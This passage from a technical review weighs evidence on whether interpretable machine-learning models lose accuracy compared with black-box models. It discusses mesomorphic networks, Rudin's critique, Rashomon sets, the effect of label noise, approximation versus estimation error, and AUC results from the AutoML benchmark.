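The mesomorphic network's significant wins over random forests and neural additive models are less informative than they seem. The tuning limited random forests to 26 leaves per tree, which made them worse. On speech data, for example, their AUC fell from 0.962 with default settings to 0.920 after tuning. With default settings, the forests did about as well as the mesomorphic network. The neural additive models scored below logistic regression on 20 of the 21 data sets that have results for both. An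 additive model can represent any logistic regression, so the low scores suggest poor training rather than a loss of accuracy from adding up separate effects.

Kadra and colleagues also adapted the method to CIFAR-10, using a large image network to generate a coefficient for every pixel. The adapted method was 87.5% accurate, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary network, again not a significant difference. But each was run only five times, with standard deviations above 1.5 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about one.

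### Is there a trade-off at all?

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as a situation in which none of the accurate models is interpretable. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that simple classifiers often perform about as well as deep networks and boosted trees when the data has naturally meaningful attributes and an analyst has prepared it well. For example, three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as well as the COMPAS risk score, which uses more than 130 factors.

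Rudin also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed data set, because analysts can use a readable model to find errors in the data and improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse.

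The AutoML results only partly support the claim about fixed data. Logistic regression with default settings came within 0.01 of CatBoost's AUC, or beat it, on only 12 of 34 data sets. Rudin could reply that nobody had refined these data sets over several rounds, and that some readable models perform better than logistic regression.

### Many accurate models

A more general argument relies on the number of models that fit the data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. If $\hat L$ is the error on the training data and $\hat f$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal F$, the set is

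$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\},$$

where $\theta$ is the extra error that the analyst tolerates. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

If the ratio is large, a simple model is likely to be among the good ones. Suppose a fraction $r$ of a large class is nearly as accurate as the best model, and the simple models are $m$ random members of that class. The chance that at least one of them is good is about

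$$1-(1-r)^m .$$

With $r=1\%$ and 526 simple models, this is 99.5%. The paper acknowledges that real interpretable models are not a random sample, so it also proves a version for simple models spread closely enough through the larger class.

Semenova and colleagues compared logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 data sets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio for each data set by sampling decision trees with seven levels. Where the ratio was largest, the training results of all five methods were within about five percentage points of each other, and the methods did about as well on new data. This suggests that when very different algorithms perform about equally well on a problem, it is worth searching for a readable model that does too.

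The experiment is weaker evidence that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. Its "large" ratios were around $10^{-39}$, and at that size the random-sample argument would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models. The researchers also set $\theta$ at five percentage points, so a model in the Rashomon set could make up to five more errors per 100 cases than the best one. Most accuracy gaps between readable and black-box models in recent tests are smaller than that.

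Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the ratio is often large in criminal justice, health care and lending. Outcomes there are noisy, and noisier data lead to larger ratios through the way analysts train their models. Simple arithmetic shows part of the reason. If chance reverses a share $\eta$ of the recorded outcomes, a classifier whose true error rate is $e$ has a measured error rate of

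$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,e .$$

With $\eta=0.3$, a true gap of five percentage points between two models shrinks to two.

### When a restriction improves accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on which models can be chosen in training, without defining the term. The expected error of the chosen model has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best allowed model, and the estimation error is the extra error from having to find that model with limited data. A restriction never lowers the approximation error but often lowers the estimation error, so the total can rise, fall or stay the same.

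The example with the outcome $x_1x_2$ shows both effects. Add noise of variance 1, divide the range of $x_2$ into $K$ known intervals, and fit an intercept and a coefficient for $x_1$ in each. With $n$ cases, estimating these $2K$ numbers adds an error of roughly $2K/n$:

| Number of linear models | Approximation error | Total with 1,000 cases | Total with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
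| 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Cutting the number of models from 16 to four raises the error with 1,000 cases but lowers it with 100 cases, where the result is also easier to read.

The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues reconciles much of the conflicting evidence, but it assumes that each complete classifier is either interpretable or not. It covers dictionaries, penalties and other limits on the whole system, and leaves out interpretability judged for individual predictions, which a generated linear model offers.

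They also show that restricting the form of a rule can make learning slower. One example is a diagnostic rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find such a rule, even if one fits the data perfectly. A fast algorithm can find an equivalent rule in a longer form, but with 20 yes-or-no attributes that rule can have up to 64,000 conditions.

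### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) finds mixed evidence in earlier tests. On 16 problems from drug research, random forests beat the best interpretable method by just under five percentage points of accuracy and 0.1 of AUC on average. The review calls this difference modest, but the AUC gap is more than three times the average gap between logistic regression and the mesomorphic network on the AutoML benchmark. Another study, on policy questions, found no direct trade-off and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

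*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outcomes, the best two were usually explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each attribute, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking. The study includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one. It does show that plain linear regression is often less accurate than other readable models, so a test that uses it as the only readable model can exaggerate the loss. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

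Kadra and colleagues' comparison did not include a tabular foundation model, and these models have since raised the accuracy expected of black boxes. The most direct evidence comes from Eisenberg and colleagues, whose TICL³ fits a linear model to each case. On small tables, it was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2, while logistic regression, which uses the same coefficients for every case, was six to eleven points behind.

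### Which data support which side

Individual data sets from the AutoML benchmark show where fixed coefficients are enough. The table gives the AUC with default settings:

| Data set | Logistic regression | Mesomorphic network | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.749 | 0.742 | 0.709 |
| Stock market | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.526 |
| Credit card approval | 0.930 | 0.908 | 0.935 |
| Income from census data | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
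| Speech sounds | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Particle collisions | 0.683 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| Board-game positions | 0.797 | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Anonymous table with about 4,300 columns | 0.712 | 0.841 | 0.897 |

Rudin's argument fits the first three rows well. The data describe people or markets, the outcomes are noisy, and the mesomorphic network and CatBoost gain little or nothing over logistic regression. Most of the seven OpenML problems that Hammer and colleagues tested were also of this kind.

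Logistic regression loses accuracy on the speech, physics and game data. In a board game, for example, the value of a piece depends on where the other pieces stand, so no fixed coefficient can describe it. The mesomorphic network recovers all the accuracy that logistic regression loses on these data. Its coefficients most need checking here, because a network that put its whole prediction into the intercept could reach the same AUC. CatBoost remains clearly ahead on the tables with the most columns.

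For images and text, Rudin makes a weaker claim, that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. The early contextual networks are consistent with this. Their results suggest that making the last step readable loses little accuracy, but because their context contained the whole image or review, they don't show that readable attributes are enough for accurate prediction. When the attributes come from a separate source, as in the Ugandan survey, an accurate system is better evidence that they matter, although even there the prediction may depend heavily on the image.
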